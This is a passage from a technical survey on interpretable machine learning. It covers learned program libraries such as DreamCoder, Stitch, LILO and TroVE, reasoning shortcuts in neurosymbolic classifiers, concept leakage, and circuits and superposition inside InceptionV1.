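DreamCoder's compression method is slow because it considers so many rewritings. Bowers and colleagues' tool, Stitch, builds a shared fragment from the outside in, starting with blanks and filling them one at a time. A partial fragment such as "3 + (blank)" matches certain places in the programs, and filling the blank cannot add matches, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save. If it has already found a fragment that saves more, it skips all those versions. Stitch is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method and uses about a hundredth of the memory, and its libraries compress about as well. But it only matches code that already has the same form, so it can miss a shared idea that only a rewriting would expose. Bowers and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for such cases.

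*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model that writes programs. A search method like DreamCoder's finds more programs, and Stitch compresses the results. A procedure called AutoDoc then prompts a language model to name and describe each new function, given examples of its use. In the text-editing tasks, Stitch extracted an expression that matches a, e, i, o or u and called it fn_42. AutoDoc renamed it vowel_regex, and a later function for replacing consonants used "not vowel_regex".

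Grand and colleagues measured the effect of the names by giving the language model a library with and without them. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Same, with unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Same, with named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
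| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO (search and named functions) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed functions made the language model worse at every kind of task, apparently because it couldn't determine when to use them. Adding names recovered almost ten points in text editing, about two in the scene questions and none in drawing. Even with names, the model did no better than with no library. Full LILO did best, but its lead over a system with the same kinds of search and no library was under one point in text editing and in the scene questions. It led by 11 points in drawing, where its results had a standard deviation of 22 points.

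The library helped more when the search didn't use a language model. Grand and colleagues froze each system's final library and ran the same timed search with it. With only the original primitives, the search solved 22% of the text tasks, 29% of the scene questions and 1% of the drawings. It solved 42%, 92% and 31% with the library from a version of DreamCoder, and 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library. This comparison is better evidence that libraries help than DreamCoder's rise from 3.7% to 79.6%, which also reflects training the recognition model.

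Some of AutoDoc's names were unhelpful or wrong. It named two functions after the pen's movements instead of the polygons they draw, and it described one of them as doubling a length that stays constant. AutoDoc writes its descriptions in sequence, so an idea that is correct for one function can carry over to another where it is false. Grand and colleagues used language models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. An auditor would still have to check each name against the code, because the program runs the same way whatever its functions are called.

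### Single-use libraries

Several systems have since dropped the compression step and instead prompt a language model to write reusable functions. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) applied this idea to formal proofs, storing small proved results, or lemmas, for use in later proofs. *TroVE* (2024) did the same with Python functions for answering questions. Both reported higher accuracy than systems without a library.

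Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, tested whether the learned libraries were responsible for the performance of LEGO-Prover and TroVE. LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the logs of its successful proofs, 1,233 lemmas reached the part of the system that writes the final proof, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE learned 15 functions on 3,201 mathematics problems. Two of them, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, accounted for all three cases of successful reuse. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented TroVE from using its library but allowed the same number of attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

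*LEGO-Prover* had suggested that many lemmas help as examples to imitate even if they can't be copied, which would explain such a low count. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text survived in the finished proofs. Retrieved lemmas resembled the proof they were retrieved for more than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely than the others to resemble two different proofs. The system therefore used lemmas in individual proofs without reusing them across proofs.

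The remaining advantage seems to have come from extra computing. LEGO-Prover runs additional processes to write and improve lemmas, so each attempt uses about six times as much computing as one by a simpler system. On a fifth of the test problems, with GPT-4o as the language model, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler system 23.1% in the same number of attempts. With equal computing, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found much the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE solved 20% of problems and direct programming solved 12%. With 15 attempts per problem for both, direct programming solved 24%, and TroVE solved 25% once the researchers had corrected an error in how it chose among its answers.

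These results may reflect the problems as much as the systems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions are too varied to need many common functions beyond those in Python's standard libraries. DreamCoder's domains had a lot of repeated structure, and newer models also appear to reuse code often when the work is more repetitive. *SEAR* (2026) studies AI agents that write control programs for robots and carry a library of skills from task to task. In the first half of one set of tasks, Anthropic's Opus reused 202 different skills 660 times in all, while other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Even so, most skills in the libraries were never used, and the most popular tenth accounted for 40–68% of uses.

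A high rate of reuse does not prove that a library helps. In *LAGO* (2026), agents took 79–86% of their instructions for subtasks from a library, but the paper cautions that this measures retrieval, not whether the retrieved content caused any improvement. *SEAR* tests the benefit more directly by comparing agents with and without a library. For the model Kimi-k3, the library lowered scores by 26 points in the first seven steps and raised them by 24 to 35 points from step 28 on, so results from the early steps alone would have suggested that the library was harmful.

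Models don't always use the libraries they are given. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gave eight models established software libraries and a short instruction to use them. In 24% of trials the model never opened the library, though stronger models used it more. If the same happens with learned libraries, an auditor who reads only the library could miss the code that solves the task.

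### Can people use what a program has learned?

Ellis and colleagues call their libraries interpretable based on their own inspection, and Grand and colleagues measured how much names helped a language model. Few studies have tested other human readers. In the most relevant one, *TroVE* asked six people to judge whether 100 programs correctly answered questions about tables. Their judgments were 13–14% more accurate when the programs used helper functions rather than only primitives. Compared with primitives alone, the six people took 31% less time with TroVE's reusable functions but 20% more with helper functions written for a single question. A function therefore seems to save a reader time only if the reader sees it again, so the low reuse rates are a problem for auditing as well as for accuracy.

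An older line of research applies a stricter test, which is whether the results of machine learning improve people's own performance. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed the term "ultra-strong" for such learning in 1988. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines the effect of an explanation as the difference in average score between two groups. Both groups study examples and then predict the outputs for new cases, but only one also receives an explanation of what the machine learned. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated a positive effect in 2018. Their participants could not reliably infer a relational concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a logic-learning program had found.

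Explanations can also harm people's performance. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested explanations of learned strategies for two simple games, and found this harm when an explanation required people to consider too many possibilities and offered no shortcuts for carrying it out. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* found that explanations written by language models were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

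In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), 50 computer science students read short functions, some deliberately made obscure, and predicted the exact output for a given input. A similar test would be easy to run on the functions DreamCoder or LILO learns. Running it with and without AutoDoc's names would show whether the names help people as much as they helped the language model. None of these experiments asked people to repair a learned program.

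### Programs from raw observation

DreamCoder's tasks mostly came as neat symbols, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that real data are far messier. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to learn programs from pairs of images alone. Each pair shows a scene before and after a change. Their model, NEO, explains the change as a sequence of operations, which might correspond to "move left" or "rotate". It learns the list of operations without labels for what they are or which ones occurred.

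NEO is biased toward short explanations. After each step k, it measures the error between its current image and the target, multiplies the error by λᵏ, where λ is greater than 1, and stops at the step with the lowest result. Suppose λ is 1.2 and the error is 0.10 after two steps and 0.09 after three. The penalized errors are 0.144 and 0.156, so NEO selects the two-step program. To check that a program describes a general change, Baek and colleagues apply it to a second scene that underwent the same change. They report that such programs transfer and that NEO can combine operations into longer programs than any in its training.

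A NEO program is a list of symbols such as "operation 5, operation 2", and a neural network carries out each operation. Unlike a DreamCoder function, operation 5 has no definition that a person can read. But training encourages every intermediate state to correspond to a valid image, so a person can display the scene before and after the operation and guess what it does.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite trade-off. Its world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, uses rules that people wrote, such as "an agent that moves right enters the next cell unless there is a wall". The system learns only the network that finds the agent and the walls in the image. A person can therefore change the rules without retraining the network, for instance to make a door open and close at every step.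 The rules are easy to read, but the system did not discover them. The network can also satisfy a rule by misreading the image, for example by detecting no agent, and the researchers had to modify the training to prevent this.

*REFACTOR-VLA* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) applied a cycle like DreamCoder's to recorded robot movements. The cycle accepted three abstractions, and two of them were enough to rewrite all 256 sampled demonstrations. Using the rewritten demonstrations barely changed the accuracy of the robot's movements. A good rewriting should preserve behavior, but this result doesn't show that the movements depend on the library. Testing that would require swapping one abstraction for another and checking whether the robot behaves differently.

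The failure of general models at abstract reasoning is no longer a good argument for systems like DreamCoder. People who made that argument often cited the ARC puzzles, which ask a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* applied DreamCoder to ARC on the reasoning that searching only grids some program could produce would rule out most wrong answers. General models now solve most of these puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A model can produce a correct grid without a program that explains it, so readability is now a better reason for program induction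 than accuracy.

### Auditing a program library

Program libraries are strongest on faithfulness, because the code that a person reads is the code that the computer runs. If an auditor changes the number of sides in a polygon program from five to six, the program will draw a hexagon. Faithfulness does not guarantee that the program is right for the task. A table of the correct answers to the training examples would also pass every check during training. DreamCoder's preference for short programs makes such a table less likely, but several short programs may fit the same five examples, and an unreadable network affects which one the search finds first.

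A function has an exact meaning in the sense that its definition determines what it does with every input, but it may not match a human concept. "Vowel" and "arch" do, while "3 plus a product" does not, and compression does not distinguish between them. When a language model names the functions, an auditor can at least test a name directly, for example by running vowel_regex on the whole alphabet. No such complete test exists for a "wheel" feature in an image network.

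There is less evidence on stability. *SEAR* found that separate runs arrived at the same concepts under different names, which suggests that comparing names would understate how much two libraries share. LILO recalculates its whole library in every cycle, and Grand and colleagues report that many functions persist but do not say how many. LILO's uneven results on drawing tasks suggest that the functions found in some runs were much more useful than those found in others.

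When DreamCoder solves a task, the program covers everything from input to output. If the input is an image, a neural network processes it only to suggest programs, and DreamCoder checks the finished drawing against the target, so a mistake by the network can delay a solution but cannot become part of it. Coverage is much lower in NEO, where a network executes every step. Coverage that is complete in principle can still be useless in practice if there is too much to read. Some of the libraries in *SEAR*, for example, include a memory file with a median length of 180,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words.

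The great advantage of code should be that it is easy to correct, since programmers already have tools for testing, comparing and undoing changes. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* describes programs that language models wrote to classify molecules, with every revision stored in a public repository. One program started with a score of 0.89 and improved gradually, apart from a setback on the second-to-last attempt. Anyone can look up what changed at that point and why. The researchers found that more powerful models typically wrote longer and more complex programs, so the programs may become harder to repair as the models improve.

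## Neurosymbolic classifiers that reach right answers through wrong concepts

A program can sort numbers directly because their meaning is already fixed, but it can't reason about a photograph until something turns the image into symbols. In a neurosymbolic classifier, a neural network does this, and a readable program or rule then turns the symbols into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified self-driving car as its main example. The network predicts whether a dashcam picture contains a green light, a red light or a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

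People usually write the rule, and training adjusts only the network. The training data typically give the right action for each picture but not the right symbols, because labeling every light and pedestrian is expensive. The network therefore has to learn what "red light" means from whether the car should have stopped. Symbol grounding is the task of connecting a symbol to what it stands for. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fails at grounding but still gives the right answers, because the rule works equally well on symbols that stand for the wrong things.

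### A shortcut with three digits

Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. One network reads each image separately, and the rule adds the two readings. If x is the pair of images, y the sum and c a pair of readings, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), over all pairs c that add up to y

Training raises the probability of the correct sum. Nine pairs of digits add to 10, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* that the formula gives the same result however the probability is divided among these pairs.

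Suppose the training set contains only two kinds of pair, a 0 with a 1 and a 0 with a 2. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets every training sum right.

| Images | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (training) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 and 2 (training) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 and 2 (new) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0 and 0 (new) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

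Both readings fit every picture of the same two pairs, so more of these pictures would not rule out the wrong one. If the training set also includes the pair (0, 0), whose readings must add up to 0, the network has to read 0 as 0, and the other two sums then fix the readings of 1 and 2.

### Counting the wrong solutions

According to Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts arise only when the rule gives the same answer for different combinations of symbols and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong assignment. More varied data can remove some shortcuts, as with the digits, but not all of them. The driving rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so a network that swaps them still gives the right answers, even if the training set includes every combination of the two.

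Let g be the true concepts in an image, β the rule and α a map from the true concepts to the ones the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α for which β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

If a network reads two bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule tests whether they differ, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps from the four true combinations to the combinations the network reports. The answer is always right if the network reports either 00 or 11 when the bits match, and either 01 or 10 when they differ. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which one is correct and 15 are wrong. If the network has to read each bit separately, only one wrong map remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

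If M combinations share an answer and all of them appear in training, they multiply the number of maps that give the right answers by Mᴹ. In a version of the driving task where the car may go only on a green light with no red light or pedestrian, one of the eight combinations means "go" and seven mean "stop". An unrestricted network could then learn any of 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 wrong maps and still give the right answers.

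A simple test also applies to tasks in which one network reads several items separately. When all the items are identical, the rule should give a different answer for each value they can take. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, so a training set with every pair of digits leaves no shortcut. The rule about differing bits fails because 00 and 11 get the same answer.

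An auditor can do this analysis before anyone trains a network, but only if the classifier has an explicit rule. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as two numbers that can trade places in an addition puzzle without violating any constraint. Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes infeasible, but Marconato and colleagues describe one tool that estimates the number in a task and another that checks whether there are any. The count covers shortcuts that a network could learn, but a particular network may still learn the right concepts.

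### Right answers from misread digits

Galván-López and colleagues measured how often networks learn the wrong concepts in practice. In one task, the system has to decide whether a 4×4 Sudoku board filled with handwritten digits from 1 to 4 is valid. In another, it adds two digits after training only on pairs that are both even or both odd, and is tested on pairs that mix even and odd. The table gives average percentages over ten runs. The first row for each task is an earlier method that learns from answers alone, and the other rows are methods that also use one labeled image of each digit.

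| Task | Method | Digits read correctly | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | answers only | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| | labeled digits, earlier method | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| | labeled digits, new method | 98.6 | 89.8 |
| Sums | answers only | 27.3 | 5.1 |
| | labeled digits, earlier method | 85.4 | 73.8 |
| | labeled digits, new method | 96.4 | 93.0 |

Trained on answers alone, the Sudoku system judged three quarters of the boards correctly but read digits little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Sudoku allows this because a valid board stays valid if all its 1s and 2s are swapped. In fact, it stays valid under all 24 ways of assigning four names to the four digits. In the addition task, the wrong readings failed when the test used new combinations.

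Even in the good results, the network probably reaches some correct answers by luck after misreading the board. If it reads 98.6% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it will read all 16 digits correctly on only about 80% of boards.

Evidence from real driving scenes is less encouraging. Marconato and colleagues summarize tests on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images, in which none of the four remedies tried, including labeling the concepts directly, removed every shortcut.

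### The program pitfall

A network can also learn wrong symbols because the program is wrong. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of supplying symbols to a program. One is to train a network together with the program, as systems such as Scallop do. The other is to prompt a general-purpose model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, to output the symbols.

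One task was to name a plant from a photograph of its leaf. The program was a decision tree from a forestry database that identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The best trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate than the best prompted one, but it may not have been better at recognizing these features. For one leaf, Gemini labeled the edge smooth and Scallop's network labeled it finely toothed. Scallop's label led to the right species, although it is hard to see any teeth in the photograph.

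Stein and colleagues asked people to check the symbols for leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and the Gemini system had not. These judges marked 58.8% of Scallop's edge symbols and 60.0% of its shape symbols as wrong. They also marked 46.7% of its texture symbols as wrong, but they agreed with one another on texture barely more than chance would predict, so texture is probably not visible in the photographs. The check covered only leaves on which the two systems differed, and Scallop's symbols may be more accurate for the others.

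The paper calls this the program pitfall. A network trained only through the program learns whatever symbols make the program produce the right answer, including symbols that cancel out the program's mistakes. In the digit example, the correct symbols also gave the correct answer, but here they may not. In one puzzle about family relationships, the program could not derive the answer from the true facts, and Scallop's network got it right by producing a made-up fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Scallop did not use the correct symbols in any of the family puzzles that only it solved. On the family puzzles overall, the best prompted system was 39 percentage points more accurate than the best trained one. On the leaves, though, an auditor who chose by accuracy alone would pick a trained system, despite its doubtful symbols.

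### Programs that fit the examples but not the request

Sometimes the network is fixed and the system has to find the program, as DreamCoder does. A few examples may then fit several programs, and one misread image can rule out the correct program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to count the transactions above $5 in a handwritten ledger. The user provides four handwritten digits and the correct count, 2. The digits are a 3, a 0 that looks like an 8, a digit that could be a 6 or a 9, and a 7. If the network reads the 0 as an 8, the correct program returns 3 instead of 2, and the search discards it.

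Their tool, SmartLabel, keeps a set of possible readings for each image, large enough that it very probably includes the true one. The program "count digits above 5" can now return 2 or 3, so it remains a candidate. So does "count digits below 4", which is nearly the opposite of the request but also returns 2, by counting the 3 and the 0. To narrow the candidates, SmartLabel asks the user questions, such as what the second digit is or what the answer should be for another list. It picks the question that would eliminate the most programs even if the user gave the least helpful answer.

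SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, which also included image editing and image search, and needed an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier question-asking methods found it in at most 65%. Users don't need to be able to read programs, but SmartLabel relies on them to answer correctly.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the concepts in the training images. In the worst case this means labeling every combination of concepts, since a flexible network can fit the labeled combinations and misclassify the rest. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Processing each object separately reduces the number of combinations to label, but in a street scene the system first has to find the objects.

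Training on a second task with the same symbols can also help. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of two digits as well as their sum, and say that this leaves only the correct reading in a small example with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). That seems to be a mistake, because a sum of 9 and a product of 20 imply a 4 and a 5 but not which image is which, so a network could still swap them. Also asking which digit is larger would prevent this swap.

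Another option is a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder to redraw the image from the symbols. This makes the classifier more like the generative models in earlier sections. The loss would rule out the shortcut with three digits, which reads both 0 and 2 as 1, because the decoder would receive the same symbol for two different digits. But it would not rule out a network that swaps 0 and 1 in the task with two bits, because the decoder would learn to draw a 0 whenever it received the symbol 1. Slot models have the same limitation, since recovering a concept does not determine its name. Redrawing a pedestrian also requires separating the person from the street, and Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for complex real images.

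Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have the network turn a few labeled images of each concept c into vectors and average them into a prototype, z_c. A new image with vector z then gets the probability

p(c | image) = exp(−|z − z_c|²) / Σₖ exp(−|z − zₖ|²)

If an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype for "0" and 3 from the prototype for "1", the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, in favor of "0". Training has to satisfy the rule while keeping images close to the right prototypes. With one labeled image per concept, the average F1 score for concepts, which penalizes both missed and false detections, rose from 4% to 96% on the addition task. On Kand-Logic, which uses scenes of colored shapes, it rose from 25% to 94%.

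That improvement takes only ten labeled digits, but the method assumes that the network encodes images of the same concept close together, which is easier to arrange for digits than for pedestrians. When Galván-López and colleagues ran a version of it on the addition task, digit accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across runs, which they attribute to some runs learning shortcuts. Their own version lowered this to 6 points. It also halved the time for each pass through the Sudoku training data, from 43.4 to 21.5 seconds, but it needs a representative list of valid solutions in advance.

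Unreliable concepts can be identified even without concept labels. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and encourages them to find different solutions. If one network classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, their averaged prediction has low confidence for both but high confidence for green lights, on which they agree. A person can then label only the uncertain concepts. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

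### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models usually start from labeled concepts and learn the rule that connects them to the answer. A network predicts concepts that people have chosen, and a simple layer, typically a weighted sum, calculates the answer from them. The knee arthritis model that experts could edit has this design.

The concept scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a model scores "bone spur present" at 0.91 for every knee with a spur at one hospital and at 0.93 at another. A reader would take both scores as a yes, but if the second hospital treats sicker patients, the final layer can use the 0.02 difference to improve its predictions. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove this leak, though it might reduce accuracy. Galván-López and colleagues note that these models remain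 prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce.

Learning the rule also creates new shortcuts, in which the concepts, the rule or both may be wrong. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. It trains on even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but never on even–odd ones. If the model represents even as 0 and odd as 1, it can learn to subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but −1 for an even–odd pair. The concepts here are accurate, so labeling them would not have exposed the wrong rule.

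### Using a pretrained model to see

*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model already trained on images and text, without further training. A typical task gives six images that follow a hidden rule and six that do not. The model lists relevant objects, properties and actions, such as "birthday cake", "colorful" and "blow", and describes each image in those terms. A ten-second search then looks for the program that best separates the two sets. In one task, the search found the rule that an image must contain a round object. When prompted for the rule directly, the same model produced one about abundance and misclassified a test image.

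Adding programs raised the average accuracy of five open models by 5.5 to 13.5 percentage points, although accuracy fell in 5 of the 25 model-dataset combinations. On scenes of simple solids, GPT-5 scored 65.0% with extended reasoning and no program, while a version without extended reasoning scored 68.3% when it supplied symbols to a program. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison may no longer favor programs.

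This design removes one cause of shortcuts. The perception model is not trained to make the rule succeed, so training does not reward it for labeling a pedestrian as a red light. But the search can still pick the wrong concept. For the rule "carrying a surfboard", one model found a program that checked only whether someone was holding something, which fit 96% of its 20 examples. With 100 examples, it found a program that also required walking and a surfboard.

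The perception step remains opaque. One model, InternVL3, listed "small" and "large" among the relevant properties but often left them out when it described the images. Wüst and colleagues suspect that size is too relative a concept, but inspecting the program cannot confirm this. Marconato and colleagues also cite findings that pretrained models can miss basic visual concepts. Using a pretrained model therefore moves the opacity into a much larger network. Its descriptions are easier to audit, though, because they use ordinary words that anyone can compare with the picture.

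Pretrained perception may also be more robust. When Stein and colleagues added 3% noise to images of handwritten arithmetic, the trained system's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points and the prompted system's by 6.

Shortcuts are a risk for every readable model whose smallest parts come from a neural network. Suppose an image grammar takes its "wheel" symbol from a network, and training rewards only the label "bicycle". The symbol could come to stand for the road under the bicycle, and the parse tree would still show a frame and two wheels in the right arrangement. The grammar that got its evidence for sky from a deep network has this risk, and so do models like NEO, in which a network carries out every operation. Having the model redraw the image gives some protection, but the names of two concepts could still be swapped. Bayesian Program Learning is safer because every step from pixels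 to strokes is explicit.

### Auditing a neurosymbolic classifier

The weak point of these systems is that their concepts may not match their names, which come from whoever wrote the rule. Training on answers does not ensure a match. A small test set can reveal the problem if it includes cases where the concepts occur separately, such as pedestrians without a red light. If the network has swapped two concepts, a person can rename them, but renaming can't separate concepts that the network has merged. The right meaning can also depend on the task. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to learn what "left of" means in different Atari games. In one game, being left of a ladder matters only on the same platform, while in another, height is irrelevant. A language model supplies a general definition as a guide. Following it too closely can lower the agent's score, but following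 it too loosely can leave the term without a sensible meaning.

In most of these classifiers, the rule calculates the answer from the symbols, so an explanation that cites those symbols is faithful to that step. The exception is the semantic loss design, in which the rule only penalizes inconsistent outputs during training and a network alone gives the final answer. A faithful explanation can still be false about the world. For example, if a car classifies a pedestrian as a red light and stops, it correctly reports the symbol that made it stop, even though there was no red light.

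A system can learn different shortcuts in different training runs, which makes its symbols unstable. When the Sudoku system learned from answers alone, its digit accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across ten runs. With one labeled image per digit, the standard deviation fell below one point.

The readable rule covers only what happens after perception, and so does a formal proof about that rule. An engineer may prove that a car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but the proof does not show that the symbol turns on when a pedestrian is present.

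Vision-Language Programs offer the best evidence on correction. Wüst and colleagues noticed that some programs relied on the colors red and gold, which fit the examples by chance but were not part of the rule. Deleting the two words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Adding a function for querying size directly brought an InternVL3 model to 96%. Both repairs took little effort and no retraining. But editing a rule is safe only if its symbols stand for the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe adapting a driving rule so that an ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency. The new rule is correct and easy to read, but if the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

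## Parts and features recovered from trained networks

If a car's network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the cause lies in layers that its readable rule does not describe, so an auditor has to look inside the network to find it. Researchers who looked inside InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, found neurons that respond to curves, fur, windows and wheels. They also found connections that assemble these parts into larger ones, although nobody had given the network a list of parts and its training rewarded only correct labels. If other networks are similar, ordinary training may already produce something like a part hierarchy, and there is less need to build one in.

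### A car detector made of windows and wheels

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the later middle layers of InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Like most neurons in this network, it applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image. Each weight connects the neuron to a detector in the layer below at one place in the grid. When that detector fires there, a positive weight raises the car neuron's output and a negative weight lowers it.

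The weights mean little until someone works out what the lower detectors respond to. Here, those detectors include ones for windows, car bodies and wheels. The car neuron responds most to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. The table shows a much simplified version with invented weights.

| Lower detector | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +2 | −1 |
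| Car body | +1 | +2 |
| Wheel | −1 | +2 |

An upright car has windows at the top and a body and wheels at the bottom, so it scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the car is upside down, the same parts score −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, and the network replaces negative totals with zero. A bicycle has only the wheels and scores 2.

The car neuron therefore resembles an And-node in an image grammar, with the relation "windows above wheels" built into its weights. InceptionV1 also has something like Or-nodes. One group of neurons detects dog heads facing left and another detects dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way.

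Olah and colleagues tested the curve detector label most thoroughly, offering seven kinds of evidence for it. For example, they drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each detector fired only near its own angle. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next one started. Neurons that respond to circles and spirals use the curve detectors as their inputs. Olah describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* how the researchers also set the weights of hundreds of neurons by hand, using a small program. The resulting curve detectors behaved much like the learned ones. *Zoom In* reports no such tests for the car neuron, so that label has weaker support.

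### Cars stored among dogs

The next layer of InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, rather than giving it a dedicated neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and they think it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

Three features can share two neurons. Suppose, for example, that the network represents a car by the activations (1, 0), a dog by (−0.5, 0.87) and a cup by (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. For a picture of a car, the result is 1 for "car" and 0 for the other two. If a car and a dog appear together, the result is 0.5 for each. If all three appear, the activations cancel out and the network detects none of them. The arrangement works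 well only if the features rarely occur together, as is probably true of cars and dogs.

Superposition makes single neurons hard to label. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a network's learned weights to a compiled program that never had source code, and interpretability to an attempt to supply that source code. Neurons, or combinations of them, correspond to the program's variables, so a neuron in superposition is like a variable that holds several unrelated values. Olah warns that until researchers can separate these values, a network may behave in ways nobody has anticipated.

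### Growing an And–Or graph on a classifier

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, applied the comparison with grammars directly by building And–Or graphs from the activations of VGG-16, a classifier later used as a backbone for CompositionalNets. They did not change the network's weights. A person marks a part, such as a sheep's head, in 3 to 12 photographs and sorts the examples into templates, such as front and side views. The algorithm then searches the network for activation patterns that keep a steady position relative to the head and appear often in unmarked photographs of sheep.

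The graph has four layers. At the top, an Or-node for "head" chooses between templates. Each template is an And-node that combines many patterns. Each pattern is an Or-node that chooses one unit, a terminal node, from a small region of the network, so the pattern can shift a little from one sheep to the next. The program selects the template and position with the highest total score, which combines how strongly each pattern fires and how well its location fits the proposed position of the head.

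The test was to find the heads of six kinds of animal in photographs already cropped to the animal. An answer was correct if the predicted center fell inside the true bounding box. The table gives the percentage correct for the part graph and two of its competitors.

| Method | 3 marked heads | 12 marked heads |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Fast R-CNN | 32.7 | 54.5 |
| Part graph on VGG-16 | 73.0 | 75.1 |

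Fast R-CNN is an ordinary neural detector. A deformable part model describes an object as an explicit set of parts that can move relative to one another, so comparing it with the part graph also compares parts recovered from a network with parts that researchers built into a model. The recovered parts performed much better, but VGG-16 had already learned from 1.3 million labeled photographs, and a model with built-in parts and features of similar quality might have done much better too. The part graph's results were less impressive on a stricter test, which required the predicted box to overlap substantially with the true one. With three marked heads, it passed 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% for Fast R-CNN. The graph gives every box from the same template the same size, which makes this test harder.

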